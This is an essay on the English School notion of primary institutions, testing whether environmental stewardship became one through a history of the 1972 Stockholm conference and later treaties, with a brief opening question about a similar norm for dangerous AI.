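# Environmental stewardship as a deep norm of international society, and whether care for dangerous AI could become another

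## What the English School means by a primary institution

Environmental stewardship is the norm that each state, and international society as a whole, is responsible for protecting the natural environment. States first accepted such a duty together in 1972, at a United Nations conference in Stockholm, and have since concluded hundreds of environmental treaties. In *Environmentalism and Global International Society*, the political scientist Robert Falkner argues that the norm has joined a small group of very deep ones, including sovereignty and diplomacy, that define what a legitimate state is and how it may act. Barry Buzan (2004) had named such norms "primary institutions" in *The primary institutions of international society*. If states took on one new basic duty within living memory, they might take on another to address a different danger that crosses borders. An obvious candidate is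 responsibility for dangerous technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI).

Falkner and Buzan write in the English School, a tradition in international relations that holds that states form a society with shared rules even without a world government. Of the school's terms, "institution" is the most confusing.

### States as a society

Most English School writers start from Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull defines international society as a group of states that recognise some common interests and values, accept that common rules bind them in their dealings with one another, and help to run common institutions. Individuals, movements, scientists, firms and other non-state actors make up what the school calls world society, which exists alongside international society. Falkner treats environmental stewardship as an important case of norm transfer, in which a norm passes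 from world society to international society, because campaigners and scientists held the idea long before governments did.

Bull used "institution" to mean "a set of habits and practices shaped towards the realisation of common goals", not an organisation. His older colleague Martin Wight made the same point with an example that Peter Wilson (2012) quotes in *The English School meets the Chicago School*. Wight had in mind institutions like marriage and property, not the League of Nations in its Geneva palace.

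Buzan labelled the two meanings primary and secondary institutions. A secondary institution is something that states design. It can be a treaty, an organisation such as the UN Environment Programme, or a regime, meaning a body of agreed rules for one issue such as fishing or arms control. A primary institution is a fairly fundamental and durable practice that evolved more than it was designed. It also constitutes the actors and their patterns of legitimate conduct towards one another. Sovereignty is the standard example. The UN General Assembly expresses sovereignty, but states created it in 1945 and could in principle dissolve it and remain sovereign.

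Rules constitute a practice when it could not exist without them. Without the rules of chess, for example, there would be no bishop and no checkmate. A speed limit only regulates driving, since people could drive without one. The philosopher John Searle, whom Buzan follows here, gave the general form of constitutive rules as "X counts as Y in context C". A printed slip of paper counts as money because people accept it as money. In much the same way, a government with a territory and an army counts as a sovereign state because other states treat it as one.

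Buzan admits that the comparison with chess is limited, because in the game of states the pieces are hard to separate from the players, and the players can reinterpret the rules during the game. He therefore doubts that anyone can usefully distinguish primary institutions that constitute states from those that merely regulate them. Trade and war, for example, have both changed what states are, even though they look like things that already-formed states do with or to each other.

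In Buzan's fuller definition, primary institutions are durable, recognised patterns of shared practice, rooted in values that the members hold in common, that help to constitute both the players and the rules of the game. They rise, evolve and decline, typically over a period that is long compared with a human lifetime. A change in practice can be a sign of either vigour or decline. Buzan sees vigour in the way sovereignty has changed over two centuries, but decline in the narrowing of the legitimate grounds for war over half a century. Changes in an institution therefore have to be distinguished from changes of institution, which is difficult in practice.

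### Bull's five, and the lists that followed

Bull named five institutions in 1977: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war, and the managerial role of the great powers. Later writers call the last of these "great power management", the accepted practice by which the strongest states have special rights and duties for keeping order. War is on the list only as a recognised social practice, which Wight called the institution "for the final settlement of differences". Bull may have had doubts about including it. Wilson noticed that Bull, in one of his last works, replaced war with international organisations without saying why.

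Bull gave each of the five institutions a chapter, but he did not fully define an institution or give criteria for including or excluding candidates. A generation later, Buzan's survey of the school compared six authors. Two of them divide their lists into types. James Mayall separates institutions from principles, and Kalevi Holsti separates foundational institutions, which define the actors and the basic rules between them, from procedural ones, which govern their regular dealings. The table shows the main entries in Buzan's comparison.

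| | Wight | Bull | Mayall | Holsti | James | Jackson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | yes | yes | institution | procedural | yes | yes |
| International law | yes | yes | institution | foundational | yes | yes |
| Sovereignty | yes | – | principle | foundational | yes | yes |
| War | yes | yes | – | procedural | – | yes |
| Balance of power | yes | yes | institution | – | – | – |
| Great power management | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
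| Trade | yes | – | – | procedural | – | – |
| Colonialism | – | – | – | procedural | – | yes |
| Human rights | – | – | principle | – | – | – |

Only diplomacy and international law appear in all the writers' lists of primary institutions. But Wilson, who went through the lists that Wight and Bull gave in different places, thought the classic writers agree only on diplomacy.

Some of the disagreement is harmless because the lists describe different societies. Wight's includes religious sites and festivals, which mattered in the ancient world, while Bull's five institutions fit the European states system up to 1945. Some of it comes from how items are classified. Sovereignty is missing from Bull's five because he had put it under another heading, with the rules that make the world a society of states. Some items also contain others, and Buzan proposes to nest them, with "master" institutions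 that stand on their own and "derivative" ones that follow from them. Non-intervention then falls under sovereignty, and boundaries fall under territoriality.

More fundamentally, writers disagree about which institution the others rest on. Holsti says sovereignty, and Mayall says international law. Buzan also suspects that the classic authors avoided nationalism and trade because both clash with the other institutions, and writers who put order first preferred a harmonious set. His own arrangement also changes. In one table of his chapter, great power management derives from the balance of power, but in a table of contemporary institutions three pages later, the reverse is true. He points out the change himself and offers both tables to open a debate. The later table has eight master institutions: sovereignty, territoriality, diplomacy, great power management, equality of people, the market,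 nationalism and, last on the list, environmental stewardship.

### What environmental stewardship means

Buzan's 2004 argument for environmental stewardship as a primary institution was barely a paragraph long. He credited Robert Jackson with the idea of a responsibility for the planet in addition to national, international and humanitarian responsibilities, and he listed species survival and climate stability as derivative institutions.

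Falkner defines stewardship more fully, as an inner core that stays stable over time and a set of outer principles that people adjust to their circumstances. The core combines an awareness that human activities threaten the planet's health with "an ethic of care for the natural environment" that makes states, individually and as a society, responsible for it. Beyond the core, environmentalists disagree about whether nature matters for people's sake or its own, and about political strategy, with some wanting radical changes to the international system and others thinking reform is enough.

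On this construction, Falkner's claim is compatible with governments arguing over who should cut emissions, by how much and at whose cost, as long as they accept that they have a duty of stewardship. But governments can easily affirm a core this thin while doing very little, so evidence that they profess stewardship is not enough to establish the claim. Falkner himself notes that the norm has risen while international society has failed to curtail climate change, mass extinction and the continuing loss of tropical forest.

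The argument matters because other theories of international relations lead to different expectations. Realists hold that states live under anarchy and that what changes is mainly the distribution of power. On this view, a state may protect its environment when that suits its interests, but doing so doesn't change what kind of thing it is. Liberals give ideas a larger role, but as influences on what states choose, not on what states are. Constructivists come closest to the English School because they accept that a new norm can change the identity of states. The remaining dispute is over what would show that states have changed.

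### Four tests

Falkner and Buzan (2019), in *The emergence of environmental stewardship as a primary institution of global international society*, developed a framework for analysing how new primary institutions emerge. They trace what environmentalism did to the normative order of international society, examine the secondary institutions that grew up around the norm, identify how all this became embedded in the constitution and behaviour of states, and assess how stewardship interacted with the other primary institutions. Each step converts into a test for any candidate:

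1. There is a clearly stated norm. States have declared, together and in public, what the duty is and who bears it.
2. States have built secondary institutions on the norm, such as treaties, organisations and regular conferences.
3. The norm has effects on what states are and do. It turns up in their laws, their ministries and their conduct, and in what other states expect of a respectable government.
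4. The norm has effects on older primary institutions. Sovereignty, say, or the market no longer means quite what it meant before.

The first two are the easiest to check, because declarations and treaties are written down, but they are also the easiest to pass. Kilian Spandler, in *The political international society* (2014), complains that the English School has treated organisations and regimes merely as materialisations of primary institutions and has seldom studied them in their own right. If he is right, frequent treaty-making is weaker evidence of a deep norm than it might seem, since organisations can develop independently of the primary institutions behind them. Regimes may also influence primary institutions. Buzan mentions plausible claims that networks of regimes, once dense enough, change how states relate to one another quite fundamentally.

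The third test is harder because governments act for many reasons, and they may clean up rivers more because of local voters than because of any international norm. The fourth seems the most demanding, because a norm that never conflicts with sovereignty or trade has probably not required much of anyone. Falkner and Buzan concluded that stewardship had changed some of the understandings and practices attached to the older institutions, and that it is likely to last.

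### How an institution rises and falls

The tests apply to a candidate at one moment. *Change in international order* (Charlotta Friedner Parrat, 2024) models how primary institutions change over time. It divides a primary institution into a practice that states keep repeating and "discursive legitimation", the norms, beliefs and expectations that justify the practice and define participants' roles. A practice can exist before it has any such justification and continue after losing it.

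An institution begins when a practice combines with norms that indicate, however loosely, what should happen, who should do it and how. States then acknowledge this combination internationally, through their conduct and their representatives' statements, and from this point Friedner Parrat counts it as a primary institution. She draws here on Cornelia Navari, another English School theorist, who suggested that the norm has to be international and not just the cause of some domestic constituency. States may then formalise the institution in a treaty or an organisation. This third stage is not logically necessary, but it has become likely in the last hundred years.

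A primary institution starts to decline when states withdraw their consent, in words and in deeds. Where a secondary institution exists, such as a treaty or organisation, the dispute will probably take place there, and governments will argue more about that body's rules than about the norm itself. Once consent has gone, the secondary institution is out of date, and its members amend its charter or apply the old rules differently. The practice may continue, with governments justifying it case by case, but it no longer helps to order relations among states. Friedner Parrat's historical case is colonial trusteeship, the supposed duty of "civilised" powers to govern other peoples for their own good.

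She infers from the model that formalisation may mark an institution's peak. States sometimes write a norm down because they already suspect it will weaken and want to preserve it, and the written rules stay fixed while the practice changes. That possibility is in tension with the second test, under which treaties are a sign of strength.

On her account, the clearest symptom of an institution's decay is that enough of the players reject the roles and relationships it prescribes. One state leaving one treaty is weak evidence of such rejection. It matters how many others follow, and whether they reject the duty itself or only the treaty. International order can survive the loss of a single institution, provided that states keep reproducing the others.

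### Diplomacy as a trial run

Diplomacy has a clear norm that states deal with one another through accredited envoys and that the host keeps those envoys safe. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations codifies this norm. Diplomacy also has many secondary institutions, and Buzan's examples are embassies, conferences, the United Nations and most intergovernmental organisations. It shapes what states are and do as well. Almost every government keeps a foreign ministry and ambassadors, and a territory whose envoys nobody will receive struggles to be accepted as a state.

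The fourth test fits diplomacy less well. Diplomacy is older than sovereignty, so there was less for it to change when it arrived, and its importance is evident in how much depends on it. Buzan observes that rulers need some form of diplomacy to make alliances, even in a society of states that share no values and live with the constant possibility of war.

Diplomacy developed in stages. Rulers in the ancient world exchanged messengers, and a study that Buzan cites counts diplomacy among the institutions of China's contending states between 770 and 221 BC. Expectations developed about how envoys should be treated, and states came to acknowledge them generally. Resident embassies, congresses and eventually the convention of 1961 gave these expectations formal shape. States have not begun a general withdrawal of consent. Governments expel diplomats and close embassies when they quarrel, but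 they do so under diplomatic rules, which allow a host to send an envoy home. Diplomacy would be in decline if many governments openly refused envoys on principle.

Wilson reports that Alan James had reservations about calling even diplomacy an institution, and that Paul Sharp regards it, in one specific sense, as a precondition of international society rather than one of its products.

### Who decides what counts

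Wilson objects that such lists rest on the personal judgement of whoever draws them up. He found some with as few as three institutions and one with 26. He grants that definitions have become tighter since Bull, but still calls them "stipulative" because researchers make them up from other academic writing, without reference to how diplomats and ministers understand what they are doing. To him, Buzan's list reads like an inventory of every general development, idea and goal that has attained some permanence over a few hundred years. If environmental stewardship counts, he asks, why not the protection of human rights, international peace and security, or sustainable development, each of which has its own rules, practices and organisations?

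The literature's treatment of stewardship gives him some support. Buzan included it in his 2004 table of contemporary institutions. Falkner (2012), in *Global environmentalism and the greening of international society*, wrote that a primary institution of environmental responsibility "is emerging". In a later book, he wrote that states accepted it in the 1970s and recognised it universally by 1992. Only the scholars' reading of the 1970s had changed between these publications.

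Wilson's remedy is grounded theory, a method from the Chicago School of sociology. The researcher starts without a ready-made definition, collects what practitioners say about their work and how they do it, and builds categories from that material.

Holsti had proposed a different test before Wilson, in *Taming the Sovereigns* (2004). He held that an institution needs patterned practices, a coherent set of ideas about what the practices are for, and rules or etiquette that prescribe some conduct and forbid other conduct. Holsti used these criteria to exclude two of Bull's five institutions, the great powers and the balance of power. He argued that great powers have undermined their supposed responsibility for order as much as they have fulfilled it, except perhaps between 1815 and 1854. He also argued that states have balanced against the strong, joined them and stood aside with seemingly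 equal frequency, so there is no consistent pattern to call a balance of power.

Wilson welcomed the scepticism but was not convinced by the method. Holsti separates sovereignty from territoriality "for analytical reasons", which is odd if institutions exist independently of the analyst, and he concedes that his list of procedural institutions is incomplete. If erratic conduct disqualifies great power management under his criteria, erratic conduct by the large polluters could also disqualify a duty of environmental care, however many declarations they sign.

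Rita Floyd (2021), in *Security cooperation as a primary institution of western international society*, replies to Wilson. She agrees that scholars have to look to practitioners, but thinks grounded theory is quite possibly unmanageable because it requires long immersion among officials, and the access and money to do it. She is also dissatisfied with Spandler's proposal to look for shared discourse, because almost anything that governments talk about together would then qualify. She proposes testing what practitioners do. The researcher takes a recurring issue and checks, from public conduct and official speeches, whether the same states respond to comparable situations in the same customary way, in broadly the same language and through the same bodies. If they do, the researcher then asks whether this conduct gives some actors a leading position and supports rules about legitimate behaviour.

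Floyd tested this method on four threats: the Crimean crisis, North Korea's nuclear weapons, climate change and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Western states responded to each threat consistently with one another, following a seemingly self-evident pattern. She concluded that the joint pursuit of security has replaced war as a primary institution among Western states, though she acknowledged that four cases only make the idea plausible. The method is more practicable than Wilson's and stricter than Spandler's, but researchers must still judge which situations are comparable and how much deviation to allow within a pattern. Its first use also added another institution to an already long list.

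Floyd distinguishes a state's motive from its aim, which is particularly useful for studying a norm that governments so often follow with mixed feelings. A state may condemn an aggressor out of conviction, to please an ally or to distract from its own record. Observers cannot know the motive, but they can see that the aim in every case is to mark the act as unacceptable. On Floyd's approach, a government that closes a polluting plant because its neighbours have shamed it still provides evidence of the practice, while a speech with no conduct behind it does not.

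## How states came to accept a duty to protect the environment, up to 1972

Private societies were campaigning to protect nature about a century before governments accepted a common duty to do so. The Commons Preservation Society formed in London in 1865 to keep builders off open land, and the Sierra Club formed in San Francisco in 1892. Their members were mostly naturalists, writers and landowners who wanted their own governments to create parks and pass laws protecting birds. The novelist Selma Lagerlöf, for example, joined the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation in 1909 (Sörlin and Paglia, *Sweden and Nature*, 2024). From the early 1900s, some of these people also lobbied governments to act together, but they achieved very little for half a century.

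### Why the early attempts failed

The Swiss zoologist Paul Sarasin persuaded his government to call a conference on the worldwide protection of nature, which met in Bern in November 1913. Delegates from seventeen countries agreed to create a commission that would collect and publish information but have no power over anyone. The commission never operated. War broke out the next summer, and the Swiss government declined to revive the scheme afterwards.

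The League of Nations was founded in 1920 with a Covenant that did not mention protecting nature. The League sponsored a convention on whaling in 1931, which Japan and the Soviet Union did not join. Its experts drafted another on oil pollution at sea in 1935, but no conference met to adopt it. Each dealt with a single resource or nuisance, and neither implied that states owed the natural world any general care.

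The UN Charter of 1945 gave the new organisation tasks in peace, human rights and economic progress, but did not mention the environment. In 1948, at Fontainebleau, 18 governments and more than a hundred private societies founded the International Union for the Protection of Nature, now the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Its members included both governments and private groups such as bird societies. It could gather experts and pass resolutions, but it had little money and no authority to bind states.

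Each failure had an immediate cause: war in 1914, depression and rearmament in the 1930s, and reconstruction after 1945. Falkner finds a common factor in the environmental movement's lack of mass support across the industrialised world, which let foreign ministers ignore it without consequence. A comparison with the labour movement supports his explanation. Labour reformers had lived through the same war and dealt with the same diplomats, but millions of organised workers backed their demands in 1919, and the peace conference created the International Labour Organization that year.

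### From a movement to a duty of the state

Many more people began to care about the environment in the 1960s. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described how DDT and other pesticides build up in food chains and kill birds, and its readers started to wonder what the same chemicals were doing to people. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, carrying about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran onto rocks off Cornwall. Oil fouled beaches in England and France, and the British government sent aircraft to bomb the wreck. The ship flew the Liberian flag, had American owners and was carrying oil for a British company, so it was hard to say which government should have prevented the accident. On 22 April 1970 about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day.

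Falkner's chapter *The Emergence of Environmental Stewardship as a Primary Institution* (2021) treats this as the turning point, when an elite concern became a mass movement that could make governments lose elections. The governments of rich countries responded quickly. Sweden set up an environmental protection agency in July 1967, the first national authority of its kind. In the United States, a law that took effect on 1 January 1970 required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major projects, and the Environmental Protection Agency opened that December. Britain created a Department of the Environment in 1970, and Canada, France and Japan followed with ministries or agencies in 1971. When delegates at Stockholm elected their vice-presidents in 1972, they chose four men, from Britain, Canada, France and the United States, who held environmental posts created within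 the previous three years.

Falkner connects the change to a looming crisis of legitimacy. Post-war governments had justified themselves as guardians of their citizens' prosperity and well-being, but pollution was a by-product of that prosperity. Once enough voters complained, a government that did nothing was failing at a job it had claimed for itself. So care for the environment became a comprehensive duty of the state at home, and within a few years the same governments presented it as a duty of all states.

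The usual account of this norm transfer is rather abstract. Sweden offers a case in which the individual steps are visible.

### Sweden's proposal

In October 1967 the biochemist Hans Palmstierna published *Plunder, Famine, Poisoning* (title translated), a polemic that became a bestseller in Sweden. That month the soil scientist Svante Odén explained acid rain to newspaper readers. The pollution drifted mainly from Britain and West Germany, according to nordics.info's *The Scandinavian states and the environment in international politics, 1970-2000*, so Swedish law could not stop it.

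Swedish diplomats also wanted an alternative to a fourth conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, which a UN committee had just proposed. They thought it would be expensive, would mainly serve the nuclear industry and the nuclear powers, and would deepen the divide between East and West. In December 1967 the deputy head of Sweden's UN mission suggested a conference on "the human environment" instead. Björn-Ola Linnér and Henrik Selin give this account in *Anthropocene (In)securities*, edited by Lövbrand and Mobjörk (2021).

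The mission knew little about the subject, so in March 1968 the ambassador, Sverker Åström, cabled Stockholm for scientific help. An official at the Foreign Ministry turned to Palmstierna, whom he knew from the movement against the Vietnam War. Palmstierna, who had started work at the environmental agency two weeks before, wrote a long memorandum on the state of the planet. Åström's speeches at the UN that year followed it closely but left out its policy prescriptions. On 3 December 1968 the General Assembly unanimously approved a conference, in a resolution that the Swedish mission had largely drafted. The resolution included the diagnosis that Palmstierna had published in a paperback about fourteen months earlier, but not his remedies.

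Sörlin and Paglia, in *The Stockholm Story*, attribute Sweden's lead to its strong popular movements, widespread social trust and the high status of research. Perhaps for that reason, its diplomats wanted more than a meeting of diplomats, and they arranged through the UN secretariat for every participating government to write a report on its own environment. The instructions forced officials to consult their national scientists. More than eighty governments wrote reports. In some poorer countries officials and researchers had hardly dealt with each other before, and Swedish embassies handed out Sweden's own study of acid rain as a model. Writing the reports obliged governments to treat the state of the environment as something they should be able to account for, though it did not commit them to any policy.

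Sweden could start the process but needed the support of larger states to continue it. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the proposal in the General Assembly and took an active part in the preparations. Swedish diplomats believed that this agreement helped to move Britain from scepticism to a more open position in 1971. The United States gave the most support. President Nixon proposed a voluntary environment fund of $100 million over five years and offered to pay up to 40 per cent of it. His government was imposing costly pollution rules on American industry and had an obvious interest in seeing trade competitors do the same.

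### The quarrel over development

Most of the resistance came from poorer countries. Many had won independence in the previous twenty years, and they suspected that rich states wanted to impose limits on others that they had not faced when they industrialised. During the preparations in 1970, India and Nigeria welcomed cooperation but insisted that it not hinder their economic development. Brazil, Chile and Yugoslavia suspected that environmental agreements would make poverty permanent, and made their support conditional on more financial and technical aid.

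Brazil, then a military dictatorship, went further than the others. Its delegates argued that a developing economy should accept some environmental damage in order to grow. They opposed environmental standards that would make exports more expensive, and rejected any wording that infringed sovereignty, even in a passage on warning neighbours of environmental disasters. They also complained that the environment was diverting the UN from peace and economic development. According to contributors to Lövbrand and Mobjörk's volume, Brazil wanted to bolster its standing as a leader of the developing world. It therefore had two quotations from Mao Zedong inserted into text that the United States had proposed for the draft Declaration, and both remain in the preamble.

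The UN made Maurice Strong secretary-general of the conference in 1970, and he had to keep these governments involved. He was a Canadian who had run an energy company and then his country's aid agency, which made him more credible to them than a conservationist would have been. In 1971 he brought 27 experts, including prominent economists from developing countries, to Founex in Switzerland. Their report distinguished the damage done by industry from that done by poverty, such as foul water, bad housing and disease, and treated development as the cure for the damage done by poverty. It also urged poorer countries to press their interests in trade, aid and technology, since isolation would hardly help them.

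The Founex argument made the duty acceptable to these governments by counting a sewer or a clinic as environmental policy. It also changed the norm. Conservationists in 1913 had wanted to protect nature from people, but by 1972 governments spoke of "the human environment" and had agreed that underdevelopment caused most environmental problems in developing countries.

*The Compromise of Liberal Environmentalism* (Bernstein, 1997) helps explain why this worked. Bernstein studied how environmental norms developed from 1972 to 1992 and rejected the common idea that a community of ecological scientists had driven them. In his account, new norms succeeded when their source was legitimate, they fitted the existing international order, and key actors saw their own interests in them. Palmstierna's science put the subject on the agenda, but economists and diplomats did more to shape the terms on which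 states accepted it.

### Twelve days in June

The conference met in Stockholm from 5 to 16 June 1972. Sörlin and Paglia, in *Twelve Days in Stockholm, June 1972*, count over 1,200 delegates from 113 countries, while Lövbrand and Mobjörk give 114 participants. More than 400 non-governmental organisations also attended. The Swedish government helped run an Environment Forum for them alongside the official meeting, and the economist Barbara Ward and the anthropologist Margaret Mead presented its views to the plenary. Several thousand young activists camped at a disused airfield outside the city.

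The Soviet Union and most of its allies, though not Romania, boycotted the 1972 Stockholm conference over East Germany's status. The invitation went to members of the UN and its specialised agencies, which included West Germany but not East Germany, and Western governments would accept the East Germans only as observers without a vote. The dispute had nothing to do with the environment, and just weeks before, the Soviet Union had signed an agreement with the United States on environmental cooperation.

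Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, opened the conference by blaming industrialised countries for most of the damage so far and accusing the United States of "ecocide" in Vietnam. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister and the only foreign head of government to attend, made the developing countries' case by asking, "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" She also said that her country did not wish to impoverish the environment any further. According to the United Nations report of the conference, speakers from developing countries put development first in the general debate, but many agreed that their national plans would have to include environmental considerations. There was general agreement that a policy of "no growth" was unacceptable.

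A group of governments had spent most of a year drafting the Declaration. China, which had replaced Taiwan at the UN only the previous autumn, had missed most of this work. On the fourth day it persuaded the conference to reopen the text. Canada's delegate warned that whoever upset the text's balance would carry a heavy responsibility, and called the Declaration the first essential step in developing international environmental law. The delegates adopted it by acclamation on the last day. China did not take part because it objected to the principle on nuclear weapons.

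Governments proclaimed in the preamble to the Stockholm Declaration that protecting and improving the human environment was "the duty of all Governments". The declaration's 26 principles cover subjects from wildlife to town planning. Principle 23 recognizes that standards suited to rich countries may be wrong for poor ones, an early hint of the later principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

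The Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) lists reservations that delegations entered in the working group on the Stockholm Declaration. South Africa objected to Principle 1, which condemns apartheid. The United States and Portugal, which still had colonies, objected to Principle 15, on planning, which condemns projects designed for "colonialist and racist domination". Turkey had reservations on Principle 21 and Uruguay on Principle 2. Hardly any of these reservations concerned the general idea that governments should look after the environment.

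The delegates also approved 109 recommendations for action, 23 of which involved environmental monitoring. They voted on these item by item and divided more often. A recommendation on family planning passed by 55 votes to 18. Only China, France and Gabon opposed a resolution against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. China and France were the two states still conducting such tests.

In December 1972 the General Assembly created the UN Environment Programme, with Strong as its first director. Its governing council had 58 seats, most of them for developing countries. Kenya's diplomats won the headquarters for Nairobi over Geneva, New York and Vienna, which the United States preferred. The programme became the first UN body based in the southern hemisphere. It was small and had no enforcement powers, and its fund depended on voluntary contributions. Older UN agencies had lobbied hard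 to keep it out of their areas of work.

### What Principle 21 requires

Principle 21 is the closest the Declaration comes to a legal rule. It confirms that states have "the sovereign right to exploit their own resources" under their own environmental policies. It also makes them responsible for ensuring that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states, or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas.

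Both halves of the Stockholm principle had precedents. The General Assembly had declared permanent sovereignty over natural resources in 1962, largely at the urging of developing countries that wanted control of foreign-owned mines and oil fields. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal had held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farms across the American border. At Stockholm, governments combined the two ideas and extended the second to cover damage to places that belong to no state. The words "jurisdiction or control" also make a state answerable for private activities, such as a smelter it does not own.

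Critics think the Declaration conceded too much. Sörlin and Paglia read it as a whole as putting development and sovereignty, especially over natural resources, above environmental concerns. IUCN was among those disappointed at the time, and its bulletin reported that national sovereignty had been "jealously protected throughout the meeting" and that countries had voted for their own short-term interests. In a later chapter of Lövbrand and Mobjörk's volume, Anthony Burke and Stefanie Fishel argue that Principle 21 damaged environmental law. They object to a legal order that centres on people and values nature for its use to them, and they would extend legal protection to other species and possibly to the planet itself.

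The text supports much of this criticism. Principle 21 concerns damage that crosses a border or reaches a common area, so a state could fell every tree on its territory without breaching it, as long as the harm stayed within its borders. Principles 2 and 4 call for protecting resources and wildlife everywhere, but Principle 2 doesn't specify who should protect the resources, and Principle 4 makes "Man" rather than states responsible for the wildlife. The more precise duty that states accepted therefore covered only harm beyond their own territory, while their broader duty to protect the environment remained vague.

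Principle 21 looks less like a defeat, though, when compared with what came before. Developing countries already claimed full sovereignty over their resources, and they were not going to give it up at a conference they had nearly refused to attend. Principle 21 kept that right but added a condition to it in the same sentence. Falkner claims only that the environmental norm has led to some reinterpretation of sovereignty, without fundamentally transforming it. Stockholm thus narrowly passes the test of whether a new norm alters older institutions.

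### Was 1972 a constitutional moment?

Falkner calls the 1972 Stockholm conference the "constitutional moment" in the greening of international society, when states adopted environmental stewardship as one of their fundamental norms. He finds this remarkable because nothing in the states system required it. Governments first took on the duty in response to demands from domestic politics and from people outside government, not to steady the balance of power or prevent international order from collapsing.

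The diplomatic record mostly supports him, although concerns about order did help the idea along once it had originated elsewhere. Sweden wanted a subject that would strengthen a divided UN. The superpowers could safely cooperate on pollution while they disagreed about nearly everything else. In 1969 NATO set up a committee on the problems of modern society, which a British minister dismissed as "blatantly cosmetic". The environment appealed to diplomats partly because it seemed to threaten few of their interests.

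A less flattering explanation is that states accepted the duty because it required almost nothing of them. The best evidence for this is a confidential report to the American Secretary of State by the delegation's vice-chairman, Herter (1972), *Report of the United States Delegation to the United Nations Conference*. He judged the conference "a considerable success" for American interests. The United States had supported all but two of the action proposals, and the exceptions, compensation for developing countries and an international fund for housing, would both have cost money. He found Brazil, which had been difficult in 1970, "particularly helpful", along with Egypt and India. He also wrote that nobody seemed to care whether the Soviet bloc was there. The Declaration was not binding either, although governments showed that year that they could write binding rules by opening the Biological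 Weapons Convention for signature.

The low cost of agreeing explains why so many governments did so, but not why they did so in 1972. Sarasin's commission would have cost almost nothing in 1913, and a sentence on nature in the UN Charter would have cost nothing. By 1972, the difference was that rich states had voters, laws and ministries behind the demand for environmental protection. Brazil also acted as if the wording mattered. It spent two years fighting over it, presumably because it expected others to cite it later in disputes about trade and aid.

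A declaration that requires little of states can also lead them to do much more later. In *Greening the Globe*, Hironaka compares this process to a swarm of bees, because many influences act together and none has to be strong. International institutions rarely have the power to impose change, but they set agendas, strengthen supporters of environmental protection within each country, and spread new ideas of what is normal. If this is right, a weak declaration and an underfunded office in Nairobi could still have had a large effect, but only states' later conduct could show it.

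Contemporaries considered the conference important. According to the United Nations record, when a General Assembly committee discussed the results, Norway's delegate noted that many speakers had called the conference a milestone. Handl (2014), an international lawyer, also calls the Declaration a milestone. The Soviet bloc stayed away because of a dispute over Germany, and China abstained over nuclear weapons, so their lack of support does little to weaken the case.

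Calling 1972 alone a "constitutional moment" still overstates its importance. The conference produced a clear statement of the norm and a first organisation to serve it. In rich countries the norm had already begun to change what governments did. Elsewhere many governments had accepted it on the understanding that development came first, and it is hard to name one whose standing in 1972 depended on how it treated the environment. Friedner Parrat's model requires a repeated practice as well as a norm, and in 1972 states' common practice still consisted of only a few treaties on oil, whales and fisheries.

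## How the duty became universal, 1972 to 1992

In June 1992 more than a hundred heads of state or government attended the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development (the Earth Summit) in Rio de Janeiro. Only one foreign head of government had attended the 1972 Stockholm conference. Brazil, the host in Rio, had been the environmental agenda's strongest opponent then. Falkner dates the norm's universal recognition to the Earth Summit. Governments still quarrelled over money and blame, but hardly any still treated the environment as a concern only for rich countries.

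The end of the Cold War helped. The political scientist Peter Haas notes in *Environment* that leaders then became less preoccupied with geopolitics and more interested in strong international institutions. But he adds that most of these changes came only in the early 1990s, after two decades of real progress in environmental cooperation.

### Treaties that widened the duty

Haas counted about 140 multilateral environmental treaties signed since 1920, more than half of them since 1973. The total depends heavily on the definition. Mitchell's database is much larger, with over 1,400 multilateral and 2,200 bilateral agreements, partly because he includes protocols and amendments (*Ronald B. Mitchell's Home Page*).

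The subjects of the treaties also changed. By Haas's figures, about half of the treaties from before 1973 dealt with conserving species or controlling plant pests and diseases, and none dealt with air pollution. Afterwards the share for species and pests fell to a quarter, while air pollution rose to 9 per cent and "framework" treaties rose from 3 to 19 per cent. In a framework treaty, states agree on a goal and a schedule of meetings and add specific obligations later in protocols, so a government can join before it knows what membership will require.

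Some of the new treaties also went further than Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which had covered only damage beyond a state's own territory. In the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments accepted a general obligation to protect and preserve the marine environment, including their own coastal waters. In the 1992 biodiversity convention, they accepted duties towards species and habitats on their own land. In both treaties, they also reaffirmed their sovereign right to exploit their own natural resources. Falkner's chapter *The Globalisation of Environmental Stewardship* (2021) describes how rule-making both reinforced the norm and reinterpreted it.

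Treaties also gave diplomats a routine. A typical treaty has a small secretariat and a regular conference of its members, who report on what they have done. Haas found that frequent meetings kept attention on an issue, and that occasional ministerial sessions helped because ministers liked to be seen at home as environmental leaders. UNEP, with fewer than 200 professional staff, helped draft dozens of treaties.

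Its work in the Mediterranean shows how the routine could change what governments wanted. In the early 1970s officials around the sea did not know what their countries were discharging into it or how much harm this did. They turned to scientists for advice, and in 1975 they adopted a joint action plan, with Israel and several Arab states among the participants. Haas thinks this ignorance helped, because politicians took risks they might have avoided had they foreseen how strongly industry would object.

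### Ministries and laws

In 1972 only Norway, Sweden and the United States had a framework environmental law, meaning a general statute rather than one on a single subject such as water or forests. UNEP's *Environmental Rule of Law* (2019) lists 76 countries with such a law in 1992 and 176 in 2017. By 2017, 164 countries also had an environment ministry or equivalent cabinet-level body, 187 had legal rules requiring environmental assessment of projects, and 150 mentioned environmental protection or a right to a healthy environment in their constitutions.

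Most states professed the duty to care for the environment before they passed a framework law on it. In 1992, fewer than half of the governments at Rio had such a law, and eleven of the 76 countries that did were former Soviet republics that had only just become independent.

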